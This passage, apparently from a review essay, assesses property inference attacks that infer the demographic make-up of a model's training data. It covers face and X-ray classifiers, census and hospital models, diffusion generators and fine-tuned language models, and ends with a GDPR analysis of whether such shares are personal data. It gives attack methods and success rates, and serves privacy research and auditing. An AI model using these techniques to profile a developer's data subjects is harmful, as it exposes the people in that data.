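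Besides the celebrity faces, Suri and colleagues compared methods on X-rays of children's hands, from which a model predicts whether the patient is older than 11; US census records, from which it predicts income; and Texas hospital records, from which it predicts the surgical procedure. In each case the attacker had to tell a 50% share from a 20% share. The table gives the distinguishing accuracy of the black-box KL method and of Ganju and colleagues' white-box meta-classifier. The last column gives n_leaked for the KL method.

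| What the model predicts | Group whose share the attacker infers | KL method (black-box) | Meta-classifier (white-box) | n_leaked (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Women | 89.6% | 57.6% | 2.1 |
| Sex, from a face | Young people | 86.4% | 81.0% | 1.6 |
| Open mouth | People with high cheekbones | 84.6% | 95.8% | 1.4 |
| Open mouth | People with wavy hair | 56.8% | 92.0% | under 0.1 |
| Age, from a hand X-ray | Female patients | 99.9% | 99.4% | 20.1 |
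| Sex, from a hand X-ray | Younger patients | 99.9% | 66.0% | 20.1 |
| Income | Women | 89.8% | 78.6% | 2.1 |
| Income | White people | 92.4% | 74.2% | 2.7 |
| Surgical procedure | Women | 89.3% | 50.0% | 2.0 |
| Surgical procedure | White people | 86.8% | 50.0% | 1.7 |
| Surgical procedure | Hispanic people | 78.4% | 50.0% | 0.8 |

The black-box KL method did better than the white-box meta-classifier in nine of the eleven rows, and both exceptions are open-mouth detectors. On the hospital data, the meta-classifier did no better than chance, while the KL method was right more than three-quarters of the time. A developer who tried only the meta-classifier would have concluded that the hospital models were safe.

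Suri and colleagues describe the hospital data as having virtually no inference risk. That fits the results for the three older methods they tested, but not for their new one, which averaged about 82% on that data when they compared a 50% share with a range of other shares.

Low accuracy shows only that a particular method failed, as the smile detector illustrates. The two older black-box methods reached 54.4% and 57.6% on it, so in 2021 the model would have seemed to reveal little about the share of women in its training data. A year later, a newer method inferred that share correctly nine times out of ten from the same kind of model.

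The X-ray models leaked far more than the others, and nobody has explained why. Suri and Evans had already noticed this using weaker methods and left it as an open question. Two face models, or two models trained on tables, can leak very different amounts, so the type of data doesn't reliably predict how much a model will leak.

The attack does not need many shadow models. With five for each candidate share, the KL method averaged 73.9% on the smile detector across ten different comparisons. The average rose to 85.3% with 50 and 89.2% with 400.

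Some older results were too high. In 2018, Ganju and colleagues reported 97% accuracy at telling whether a model's census training data was 38% or 65% women. Suri and Evans could reproduce that figure only in the original set-up, where the attacker and the trainer shared records and the two kinds of training set differed in size and label balance. Once they removed those differences, the accuracy fell to 62%. The meta-classifier had apparently been detecting something other than the share of women. Parisot and colleagues drew all their training sets from a single pool of photographs, so their figures may be inflated too.

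Under the stricter conditions, the meta-classifier did much better when the proportions being compared were far apart. It still distinguished census models trained on no white people from those trained on 87% white people with 99.9% accuracy.

### Does the model's task matter?

Suri and colleagues expected a model to leak more about groups connected with its task. To test this, they chose the four face models in the table because the correlation between task and group differs across them.

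The KL method's average accuracy was 62% for open mouths and wavy hair, where the correlation was about 0; 85% for smiling and being a woman (correlation 0.14); 86% for sex and youth (0.28); and 77% for open mouths and high cheekbones (0.42). Accuracy was lowest where there was no correlation, but it did not rise steadily as the correlation increased. The 62% partly reflects the method, since the white-box meta-classifier averaged 86% on wavy hair.

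Four pairs are too few to settle the matter, especially as each pair changes both the task and the group. The X-rays allow a cleaner comparison because the correlation stays the same when the task and the group are swapped. Suri and colleagues tested one set of models that predicted age while the attacker inferred the share of female patients, and another that predicted sex while the attacker inferred the share of younger patients. Average attack accuracy was 94.5% for the first set and 99.8% for the second, and average n_leaked almost doubled, from 12.1 to 22.6. A developer therefore cannot assume that a group's share is hidden just because the group has little to do with what the model predicts.

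### Classifier results since 2022

The face models in these experiments were small even for their time. Suri and colleagues used an eight-layer network, the smallest they could find that did the task reasonably well.

In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested property inference on three standard image networks with between 18 and 121 layers. Their attacker had black-box access and trained a meta-classifier on the confidence scores of shadow models. Accuracy was 85% to 89% for the share of animals in CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. It was 62% to 75% for the share of indoor scenes in photographs of places, and only 51% to 54% for the share of people with arched eyebrows in pictures of celebrity faces.

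The high figures are weak evidence about groups of people. When a model sorts pictures into cats, dogs, ships and lorries, the labels already determine which pictures show animals, so changing the share of animals changes the mix of right answers. The same is true of kitchens and beaches. Eyebrows were the only property separate from the labels, and the attacker was practically guessing about them.

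Deeper networks may still leak group composition. Liu and colleagues used an approach much like the one that had reached only 57.6% accuracy on the small smile detector, where the KL method reached 89.6%. They raised their accuracy on the faces to between 60% and 63% by measuring how much they had to alter each picture before the model changed its answer, and giving these distances to the meta-classifier as well. With only 100 target models, this is a modest but plausible sign of a leak.

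In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, Naidu (2026) tested classifiers for income, faces and short biographies, among others. The training sets came from only one demographic group, which makes the leak as large as possible. Naidu measures leakage as a gap in accuracy and treats a gap above 10% as detectable. For models that predict income from recent US census data, the gap was about 15% before any defence. This measure differs from distinguishing accuracy, so the figure cannot be compared with the 89.8% in the table. The result shows that a model's answers can still reveal an extreme imbalance, but not whether they would reveal a moderate one.

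### Generated faces

Generators have given more precise results than classifiers, which makes sense because they are trained to imitate their training data. Hu and Pang trained 20 diffusion models on pictures of celebrity faces, with men making up between 10% and 50% of the pictures. They estimated the share of men in the training data by counting the men in the generated pictures. The estimates were wrong by at most 6.8 percentage points, and the average error ranged from 1.0 to 3.9 points across the four types of model.

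About 500 generated pictures were enough to estimate the share of men in the training data, and generating more hardly changed the estimate. Hu and Pang also saved one model at ten stages of its training and found that the estimate grew more accurate as the pictures became more realistic. A developer who improves such a generator may therefore also make the composition of its training data easier to infer.

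These were small models from 2023 that generated 64-by-64-pixel images, and half of them were trained on only 1,000 photographs. They also distorted the mix somewhat. For example, one model trained on equal numbers of men and women generated about 46% men. An error of about four percentage points matters little when the true share is 50%, but it would be serious if the true share were 10%.

### Patients in a language model's training data

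For language models, the most detailed figures come from PropInfer, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues built from the patient-doctor conversations. After they removed the unclear cases, 29,791 conversations remained, almost two-thirds of them with women. From these they made training sets of 6,500 conversations each, three in which women were 30% of the patients, three with 50% and three with 70%. They then fine-tuned Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3, which are openly available models with seven or eight billion parameters.

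The next table shows the average error in the estimated share of women, in percentage points, across the three shares. "Replies only" means the model learned to write only the doctor's answer. An attacker who ignored the model and always answered "50%" would be wrong by 13.3 points on average.

| Model | Replies only, counting | Replies only, word frequencies | Whole conversation, counting | Whole conversation, word frequencies |
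|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Simple counting worked very well when the model had learned the whole conversation. On Llama-3, 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below 2 points.

When the model had learned only the replies, counting was worse than always answering "50%", because the original, untuned models already produced between 63% and 68% women when asked to write a patient's message. For the Llama-1 models whose true share was 30%, the estimate was 36.5 points too high, or about 66%, which is close to the untuned model's share. Where the true share was 70%, the error was only 1.5 points, but that looks like a coincidence, because 70% is also close to the untuned model's share.

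The word-frequency method extracted more information from the replies. Its estimates were off by 8 or 9 points on the two Llama models, which is clearly better than a blind guess, but it was not meaningfully better than guessing on Pythia.

Huang and colleagues also tried to infer, using only the counting method, how common three kinds of medical problem were in a larger set of 50,000 conversations. Mental disorders made up 5.1% of the set, digestive disorders 12.7% and childbirth 10.6%. Doctors name the problem in their replies, so it should matter less which part of the conversation the model had learned. This was true of Llama-3, where the error for digestive disorders was 1.8 points whichever part it had learned, and the error for mental disorders rose only from 0.6 to 1.4 points.

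Errors of this size matter more for a rare condition. When Pythia was trained to produce only the replies, the estimate for mental disorders was off by about 1.8 percentage points, more than a third of the true share. The estimate from the untuned Pythia was off by the same amount, so the attacker learned nothing from the fine-tuned model.

The estimates for childbirth were poor throughout, with errors between 4.6 and 8.0 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models reluctant to write about pregnancy and abortion. That could partly explain the errors for Llama-3, but Llama-1 and Pythia were released without such training and did no better. A simpler possibility is that the untuned models rarely write about childbirth and fine-tuning only partly changes this.

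In 2026, the same four researchers published *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, which extends the method to a newer model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and adds a set of medical calculations. The property inferred from this set is the share of records that mention a particular formula for kidney function, about 5% in the original data. The use of a formula is not a characteristic of patients in the way that sex or a diagnosis is.

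### Large imbalances and exact shares

It is much easier to tell that a classifier's training set is lopsided than to find a group's exact share of it. Suri and Evans measured the smallest gap between two shares that their methods could detect with an average accuracy of at least 75%. For the share of women, the gap was 50 percentage points in both the census data and the faces. For white people in the census data and young people among the faces, it was 60 points. The gap was smaller only for the X-rays, at 20 points. The KL method has since done better, but Suri and colleagues tested only whether it could tell two shares apart and left direct estimates to later work.

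Census models trained without any women, or without any men, were almost always recognisable. For the face data, accuracy was far from perfect even when a group was completely absent.

Suri and Evans's direct estimates, made with white-box access, were rough. The average squared errors they report imply a typical error for the share of women of about 17 percentage points for smile detectors and 23 for census models. Always answering "50%" would have given a typical error of about 32 points. For the share of white people in the census data, the typical error was 30 points, so the attacker learned almost nothing. The X-rays were again the exception, with a typical error of about 3 points.

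An n_leaked figure can overstate how much a model reveals. For a direct estimate of a share α, Suri and Evans calculate n_leaked as α(1 − α) divided by the squared error, and they report 6 records for white people in the census data. But someone who always answers "50%" without looking at the model would score 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² = 24 records whenever the true share is 40%. For estimates, the error in percentage points is more informative.

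Even a high distinguishing accuracy can mislead outside the laboratory, where the two candidate shares are rarely equally likely. Suppose that, of 1,000 smile detectors, 900 come from populations with 50% women and 100 from populations with 20%. An attacker who is right 89.6% of the time about both kinds will correctly flag about 90 of the skewed models but will also flag about 94 of the balanced ones, so more than half of the flags will be false.

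## Would the inference work on a deployed system?

Nobody appears to have publicly shown property inference working on a commercial product. A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no case in which someone inferred the group composition of a product's training data and the developer later confirmed the figure. In 2022, Suri and colleagues wrote that researchers had established the method's effectiveness "only in very controlled settings so far".

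The evidence about products is therefore indirect. Laboratory attackers usually have data like the developer's, two candidate shares to choose between, the target model's architecture and training method, and its confidence scores. An outsider attacking a real smile detector might have none of these. Suri and colleagues weakened their simulated attacker in one respect at a time and measured how much accuracy the KL method lost. Their figures are averages over ten pairs of shares, so the method's initial accuracy on the smile detector is 85.3% here, not 89.6%.

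### Guessing what kind of model it is

A query service rarely reveals what type of model it uses. Suri and colleagues tried every pairing of four types of model that predict income from census records: a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs; and two small neural networks. The table gives the accuracy of distinguishing models by the share of women in their training data.

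| Target model | Random forest as shadow model | Linear shadow model | Two-layer network as shadow model | Three-layer network as shadow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.1% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Linear model | 93.2% | 100.0% | 76.4% | 80.8% |
| Two-layer network | 69.7% | 56.6% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| Three-layer network | 69.3% | 56.3% | 82.2% | 81.1% |

Getting the number of layers wrong did not weaken the attack. Linear shadow models were almost useless against a neural network, presumably because they are too simple to imitate one. But an attacker who didn't know which type of model the developer used could train three-layer networks, which scored above 80% against all four types. Not knowing the architecture seems to be a fairly small obstacle, at least for small models trained on tabular data. It may be even smaller for image models, since many developers pick from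 a few popular designs.

### Starting from someone else's network

Developers often build an image model on a network that somebody else has trained on a large collection of images. This network, called a feature extractor, turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the developers train only a small classifier on those numbers.

Suri and colleagues tested what happens when only the attacker takes this shortcut. The developer trained the smile detector from scratch, while the attacker built shadow models on FaceNet, a network pretrained on other faces. The attack's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.0%, and average n_leaked fell from 3.2 records to 0.5. Part of the drop probably came from the shadow models being a poor imitation of the developer's model, because they were also worse at detecting smiles (about 82% correct, against 92%). On the hand X-rays, the same kind of mismatch lowered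 the attack's accuracy only from 96.7% to 91.2%.

A shared feature extractor can help the attacker. When the developer and the attacker used the same one for the X-rays, the attack's accuracy was between 93.0% and 99.6%, depending on the classifiers they put on top. Suri and colleagues explain why sharing could either hinder or help the attack: the developer trains fewer parameters, so fewer can hold traces of the data, but the attacker also has fewer possible models to imitate. If a handful of pretrained networks dominate the market, an attacker can try each in turn.

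A pretrained network has also already learned from other data, and the attacker may infer the composition of that data instead of the developer's. Huang and colleagues chose Llama-1 and Pythia partly because both were released before the medical conversations, so neither could have been trained on them earlier. An attacker studying a real medical chatbot could not count on that. Even with this precaution, the untuned models wrote mostly female patients, which caused errors in the counting method when fine-tuning covered only the doctors' replies.

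### Labels, scores and quotas

When the smile detector returned only "smiling" or "not smiling", the inference's accuracy fell to 77.8%. Querying ten slightly altered copies of each photograph raised it to 79.3%. Suri and colleagues report smaller drops in the other tests, from 82.5% to 77.3% for the share of women in the census data and from 99.8% to 96.3% for the share of younger patients in the X-rays.

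For the smile detector, accuracy fell most at certain shares of women, such as 20% and 80%, and hardly changed at 0%, 10% and 100%. Hiding the scores therefore gives the least protection to developers with the most lopsided data. Many services do not hide them anyway. Suri and colleagues mention that Google's and Clarifai's image services returned scaled scores for the top 10 or 20 labels.

A quota on queries would rule out the ten altered copies, but those added only 1.5 percentage points. A strict cap on the number of different photographs might hinder the attack more, but the label-only experiment did not test this. Price is unlikely to stop anyone, since 10,000 queries would cost between $10 and $100 at the rates De Cristofaro reported in 2020. Quotas matter even less for generators, where about 500 outputs were enough in the experiments with face and patient data.

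### Whose faces does the attacker have?

The assumption that worries me most is the one about data.

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker and the developer take their data from two halves of the same dataset. An attacker who wanted to know the make-up of a bank's customers would have to use whatever other data was available, such as celebrity portraits. Suri and colleagues call matching data a strong assumption that is often unlikely to hold, and they left weaker versions to future work.

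Membership inference research offers a rough analogy. In *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022), the developer trained the model on small images from one source, and the attacker had only images from another. This mismatch lowered the attacker's success in most cases. Property inference might suffer more, because the attacker is looking for a subtle effect of the mix of people in the training data, and a difference in lighting or camera could easily hide it.

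Newer evidence comes from giving the attacker better data than usual. In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the attacker's photographs with reconstructions of the target model's training photographs. For celebrity faces, accuracy at telling a 50% share of women from a 90% share rose from 63% to 81% when reconstructions made up a quarter of the attacker's data, and to 88% when they made up three-quarters. Data quality clearly matters a great deal, at least with shadow models trained on only 200 photographs each. The method makes less sense as an attack, because anyone who can reconstruct that many training photographs could count the women in them directly.

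The same team tried shadow models copied from the target, which an attacker can make by querying it and training a new model on its answers. On the celebrity faces, accuracy at telling 45% from 55% was 98% to 99% with copied models, compared with 70% with ordinary shadow models, where it varied widely between runs. If this worked on products, an attacker would need to know almost nothing about the developer's methods, but I would not expect anything like 99% in practice. The attack needs examples of both candidate mixes, and an outsider has only one product to copy, so every copy would have the same unknown mix.

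The attacker may also pick the wrong candidate shares. If the candidates are 20% and 50%, the test will assign a model trained on 35% women to one of them, and the attacker can't tell from the result that both are wrong. Estimating the share directly avoids this problem but gives a much rougher figure.

### Balancing and updates

A developer who notices that only 10,000 of 50,000 faces are women's may discard 30,000 photographs of men before training to balance the groups. Developers do this for fairness, often without considering secrecy. In tests by Suri and colleagues, this kind of balancing cut the attacker's accuracy to below 54% for the smile detector, below 57% for the census models and about 60% for the X-rays.

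In such a case, the attacker correctly infers that the model was trained on equal numbers of men and women, but learns nothing about the original data or the customers it came from. An attacker who infers "50% women" from a commercial model can't tell whether the developer's customers are evenly split or the developer balanced the data before training.

Products also change after release. Naidu took models trained only on men's census records and trained them further, mostly on women's records, with a penalty for treating the sexes differently. The gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 14.3% to 2.5%. Later training can therefore remove a signal, but this result is weak evidence about ordinary updates, which rarely combine data from one missing group with a fairness penalty. Naidu tested only an attacker who compares accuracy on the two groups, and a method that uses confidence scores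 might still find a signal.

### When skewed models are rare

An attacker who tests many products, or picks one at random, also has to allow for how rare skewed models are. In the earlier example, one smile detector in ten was skewed, and just over half of the flags were false. If developers trained only 5% of smile detectors on 20% women and the rest on 50%, and the test is again right 89.6% of the time about both kinds, the chance that a flagged model is really skewed is

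(0.05 × 0.896) / (0.05 × 0.896 + 0.95 × 0.104) = 0.0448 / 0.1436 ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of the flags would be false. With a test that is right 71% of the time, about 89% would be false. For half the flags to be correct, the test would have to be right 95% of the time.

Querying the same model again does not solve this, because many of the errors come from balanced models that happen to resemble skewed ones, and they will still do so when queried again. Independent evidence does help. If complaints or a leaked document had already put the probability of skewed data at 50%, a flag would raise it to 89.6%. A clean result is more trustworthy than a flag. About 99.4% of unflagged models would be balanced, although 95% of all models were balanced to begin with.

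### An audit for missing groups

*Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) presents a version of property inference for journalists and researchers who suspect that a developer neglected some group. The auditor specifies only one candidate composition, the one the developer should have used, such as half men and half women. The auditor then looks for evidence against the null hypothesis that the training data came from a population with that composition.

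The method relies on overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on cases close to its training examples. A model trained only on men will be a little more accurate about men, and a little less accurate about women, than one trained on both. Over the whole population these differences nearly cancel out, so the auditor has to compare the groups:

1. The auditor trains two models on balanced data, a shadow model and a stand-in for the product.
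2. The auditor trains a simple classifier to tell these two models apart by their accuracy on batches of queries.
3. The auditor measures how much better this classifier does on men than on women.
4. The auditor repeats all this with fresh random samples, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.
5. The auditor puts the real product in the place of the stand-in and measures the difference once more.

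If the product's difference is larger than 90% of those that arose by chance, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. With this threshold, the audit wrongly flags one balanced model in ten.

Juarez and colleagues report an AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 80% to 100%. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the audit gives a randomly chosen model with skewed training data a higher score than a randomly chosen model without it. Guessing gives 50%.

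The 80% to 100% range applies to models trained on nobody from the neglected group. The figure was lowest for a gender-recognition program trained only on white faces. For two other tasks, the team included some members of the neglected group in the training data. One set of models predicted a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin, with Asian patients underrepresented relative to white ones. The other predicted income, with women underrepresented. The auditor expected 50% in each case.

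| Neglected group's actual share | AUC-ROC, warfarin dose | AUC-ROC, income | Skewed models detected, warfarin dose | Skewed models detected, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| 10% | 92% | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| 20% | 63% | 71% | 38% | 41% |
| 30% | 58% | 59% | 24% | 24% |
| 40% | 49% | 50% | 12% | 15% |

At a share of 20%, the audit misses about six in ten skewed models. If it did equally well on smile detectors, and 5% of them were skewed, fewer than one flag in five would be correct. Juarez and colleagues did not measure how often a flag is correct because that depends on how common skewed training data is among commercial models, which they had no estimate of.

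The auditor must know the learning algorithm, its settings and the approximate size of the training set, and needs representative records labelled with each person's group and the right answer. Juarez and colleagues think that patents, white papers and product documentation reveal much of this. Their method still works with some uncertainty about size. For celebrity faces, the AUC-ROC was 98% when the auditor had an eighth of the data, but fell to 79% with a sixteenth. The algorithm makes more difference. In tests for a shift in the share of women, the AUC-ROC ranged from 43% to 89% across seven algorithms for predicting income.

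One of their experiments is relevant to developers who combine data from several sources. The auditor expected celebrity faces, half young and half old, but the developer had mixed in faces from a second collection while keeping the ages balanced. The audit flagged 8% of these models, no more than chance would produce, so the unexpected source did not cause false alarms. The experiment doesn't show whether the audit would still detect that old people were missing from such a mixture.

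### Why an accuracy gap is not a head count

If a face analysis product makes more mistakes about one group, that doesn't necessarily mean its developer trained it on too few of that group's faces, so comparing error rates may not replace shadow models.

Juarez and colleagues also tested this shortcut. It worked very well on faces. For the gender program trained only on white people, its AUC-ROC was over 99%, compared with 80% for their own method. It failed badly on income. Models trained on data that was 80% men were right about 77.5% of men and 80.3% of women, apparently because women's incomes in this data were easier to predict. An auditor who blamed the gap on missing data would have wrongly concluded that men were underrepresented, and the shortcut's AUC-ROC was 0.2%, almost perfectly wrong. The presence or absence of an accuracy gap therefore doesn't establish whether a group was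 underrepresented.

*Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, is the best-known audit of commercial face analysis. It found that products for classifying gender performed unequally across combinations of demographic groups (recounted in Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022, *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*). A follow-up found that IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had updated their products within a year. This was a success for outside auditing, but an audit of this kind measures errors on the auditor's own photographs, and unbalanced training data is only one possible explanation for those errors.

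Dooley and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard it can be to explain a gap in accuracy between groups. They added blur, noise and other damage to more than 45,000 photographs and checked whether three openly published programs could still find the faces. The programs did worse on older people and on people who looked masculine, as had the products of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in an earlier test. If such gaps simply reflected how many people from each group were in the training data, all these developers must have used too few photographs of men, which is possible but seems unlikely.

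The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main official evaluation of face recognition. Its *FRTE Demographics* separates two kinds of error. A system may fail to match two photographs of the same person, often because of poor picture quality, for example when dark skin is badly lit or the camera is at the wrong height for a tall person. A system may also match photographs of two strangers, mainly because their faces are alike. NIST adds that too few training images of a group can also cause false matches, so the suspicion about training data is reasonable.

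False matches also depend on the database the system searches, which is separate from its training data. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, tested five commercial algorithms on 333 volunteers. All five gave strangers higher similarity scores if they shared a sex and race. If a watchlist is mostly male, a man who is not on it is therefore more likely than a woman to be mistaken for someone who is, whatever faces the developer trained on.

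NIST's recent results show both influences. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes searches of a database of about 350,000 people. In one highlighted case, the rate of false matches was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. In another, it was at most three times the rate for Eastern European women. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced in August that newer results had come out.

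The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances as an Eastern European woman of resembling someone of her own group. That alone could explain a threefold gap, but not a 200-fold one. Other algorithms did far better on the same photographs, so something about how the developer built this one must be responsible. The training data is an obvious possible cause, but the gap doesn't show whether East Asian women made up 1% of it or 20%.

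## Is the group composition of a training set personal data?

Suppose an attacker overcomes these obstacles and correctly infers that 20% of the faces in the smile detector's training set were women's. Under the GDPR, that figure is almost certainly not personal data, because it isn't about any of the 50,000 people in the set. This is a better explanation than the usual one, which is also true, that nobody can pick out one face from a percentage. The difference matters because a percentage can become information about a particular person, for instance when the attacker knows that Anna is in the set and the share is close to 100%.

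### The four elements

The most detailed guide to the definition is *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007), by the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of national data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced in 2018. The opinion interprets the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the core of the definition has not changed. The opinion divides the definition into four elements, all of which information has to satisfy: "any information", "relating to", "identified or identifiable" and "natural person". The opinion was never binding, although the EU's highest court later adopted much of its reasoning.

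The statement "20% of the training faces were women's" easily counts as "any information". The Working Party interprets the term to include facts and opinions in any format, whether or not they are true or proven. An attacker's estimate that is off by 17 percentage points therefore qualifies as readily as an exact count.

The "natural person" element is also easy to satisfy, since the faces belong to human beings. It would exclude a firm's transaction volume, and normally also the composition of an archive of Victorian portraits, because the dead are not natural persons in this sense. However, the Working Party points out that information about a dead person can also relate to a living one. If a dead woman had haemophilia, her living son has it too, because the gene is on the X chromosome, so the fact about her is also personal data about him, even if it doesn't mention him.

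The sentence usually fails on "relating to". The Working Party accepts three kinds of link between information and a person, and any one of them is enough:

- Content: the information is about the person.
- Purpose: someone uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate the person, treat them in a certain way or influence them.
- Result: its use is likely to affect the person's rights or interests, even in a minor way.

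The price of a house is information about a building if someone uses it only to illustrate prices in the district, but it is personal data about the owner if a tax office uses it to work out what the owner owes. In another of the Working Party's examples, a taxi company tracks its cars by satellite so that it can send the nearest one to each customer. The company could also see who speeds and who is resting, so the locations relate to the drivers too, even though the company doesn't intend to assess them.

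In content, the statement "20% of the training faces were women's" is about a collection of photographs. It would be just as true if Anna had never been photographed, and nobody can tell from it whether she is in the set. Whether the figure relates to her by purpose or result depends on how people use it. An auditor who uses it to criticise the developer is not evaluating Anna. The figure could also relate to someone who is not in the photographs. The Working Party says that a garage's service records relate to a mechanic if the garage uses them to check his productivity. By the same reasoning, if a manager cites "only 20% women" in the appraisal of the engineer who chose the photographs, the figure is personal data about the engineer.

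Read loosely, the "result" test would cover most statistics. An insurer that raises premiums in a town because of a percentage treats every resident differently from people elsewhere. The Working Party warns against overstretching the rules. A natural place to stop is the point where someone applies the percentage to a person. Until then it is a statement about the town, but once it leads to the note "high-risk area" in a resident's file, that note is personal data about the resident.

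The remaining requirement is that the person is "identified or identifiable". A person is identifiable if someone could distinguish them from everyone else in a group, with or without a name. Recital 26 counts only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and the Working Party's factors for judging this include the cost, the purpose and the advantage that person expects. An organisation that keeps data for ten years should also consider how technology might allow someone to identify people in the ninth year. Future technology is hardly a concern for a percentage about 50,000 people, because better property inference would make the percentage more accurate but would not add a record to which anyone could attach a name.

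Identifiability is the weaker of the two grounds for saying that group composition isn't personal data. CelebA, the collection used in many of the experiments, shows more than 10,000 celebrities, and anyone can find out who many of them are. The share of women in CelebA is still not personal data about any particular celebrity, because the figure isn't about them individually.

### What the GDPR says about statistics

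Under recital 162, the GDPR applies to the processing of personal data for statistical purposes. The recital adds that a statistical purpose implies that the result is aggregate data, not personal data, and that it is not used to support decisions about a particular person. If the developer counts the women in its 50,000 photographs, the GDPR therefore applies to that processing, but the resulting total is normally not personal data.

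Recital 162 is the best textual support for treating group composition as anonymous, but it doesn't settle every case. A recital helps interpret the law but cannot override the definition in Article 4. This one also describes someone who summarises records they hold, whereas an attacker infers the summary from a model. Still, it would be strange if a percentage that was anonymous when the developer published it became personal data when an outsider worked it out.

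The Working Party points out that aggregates can identify people if the sample is too small or a category has only one member. If a town of 6,000 has only one doctor, a figure about the town's doctors is about that person. Statistical offices therefore set a minimum group size for publication, and drop or blur categories that would identify someone.

An attacker may have data protection obligations even when the percentage they infer is anonymous. Training shadow models on faces takes thousands of photographs sorted by sex, and these are personal data if the people are recognisable. A researcher in the EU would need a legal basis for using them.

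### An IP address, an exam and a failed bank

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final say on what counts as personal data. In *Breyer* (2016), a German politician objected to federal websites storing their visitors' IP addresses. The addresses changed with each connection, and only a visitor's internet provider knew which customer had used which address. The Court held that data can be personal even if no single party holds all the information needed to identify someone. The addresses were personal data for the website operator if it had legal means of obtaining the provider's records, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. They would not be if the law prohibited the identification, or if identification took so much time, money and labour that the risk of it was insignificant.

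Information an attacker could find elsewhere therefore counts, such as a list of the people in the training set. But the provider's records linked one address to one customer, and the list does not link a percentage to one person. An attacker who has the list and learns that 20% of the faces were women's still can't tell whether Anna's was one of them. The list helps only when the share is extreme or the set is tiny.

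*Nowak* (2017) concerned a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and asked to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data about him, and that the comments also related to the examiner. Information relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to a particular person, which is nearly the Working Party's test. An inference about Anna is therefore not exempt from the GDPR just because it is an assessment. But the test requires a link to "a particular person". Nowak's result counted towards the pass rate for his exam, but the pass rate was not information about him in the way that his own mark was.

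The most recent of these rulings is the CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025). SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) gives the background. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. It invited them to comment and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, the comments carried codes instead of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reprimanded the SRB for not telling the commenters about Deloitte. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision because the EDPS had not shown that Deloitte could identify the commenters. The CJEU set that judgment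 aside and sent the case back.

The CJEU held that a personal opinion relates to its author by its very nature. Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous confirmed European court decides* explains that the EDPS therefore did not have to examine the content, purpose or effect of each comment. The ruling would also cover the emails used to train the spam filter from the opening examples, since they express their authors' views. It seems unlikely to cover "80% of the emails were negative", because that figure is not anyone's opinion.

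Coded data are not always personal data for the person who receives them. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) calls this the relative nature of personal data. The same comments could be personal data for the SRB, which could look up who wrote them, but not for Deloitte. (The duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data, so the SRB's duty did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them.) A group figure could be relative in the same way. A stranger who reads that 95% of a clinic's patients had diabetes learns nothing about any particular person, but a neighbour who has seen Anna in the waiting room can infer that she probably has it.

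### Is it a privacy breach?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about property inference. Domingo-Ferrer judges it by the standards of statistical disclosure control, the field that studies how to publish statistics without exposing people. In this field, identity disclosure means linking a piece of data to the person it describes, and attribute disclosure means determining a confidential fact about a person "with great precision". Inferring the share of women in a training set does neither. He also argues that EU rules treat releasing a model as if it were as risky as releasing the training data, which pushes developers towards defences that can lower accuracy by ten or more percentage points. That loss is hard to justify if the threat is mostly imaginary.

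For the smile detector he seems plainly right, and the second element of the legal definition leads to the same answer. But his examples make the case easier, because none of them is the kind of fact that people hide about themselves. They are whether a classifier's training data included Google traffic, whether its images were noisy, and whether an image generator learned mainly from white men.

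Domingo-Ferrer's own definitions also allow attribute disclosure without identity disclosure. If five records might be Neil's and all five show the same income, an attacker knows Neil's income without knowing which record is his. Domingo-Ferrer applies this reasoning to membership inference but not to property inference, where it fits just as well. If an attacker infers that everyone in the training set shares an attribute and knows that Neil is in the set, the attacker knows that Neil has that attribute.

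The phrase "with great precision" creates a gap between the two fields. Concluding that Neil has a 61% chance of having diabetes is not attribute disclosure in Domingo-Ferrer's sense, but a lawyer would have little doubt that the conclusion is information about Neil.

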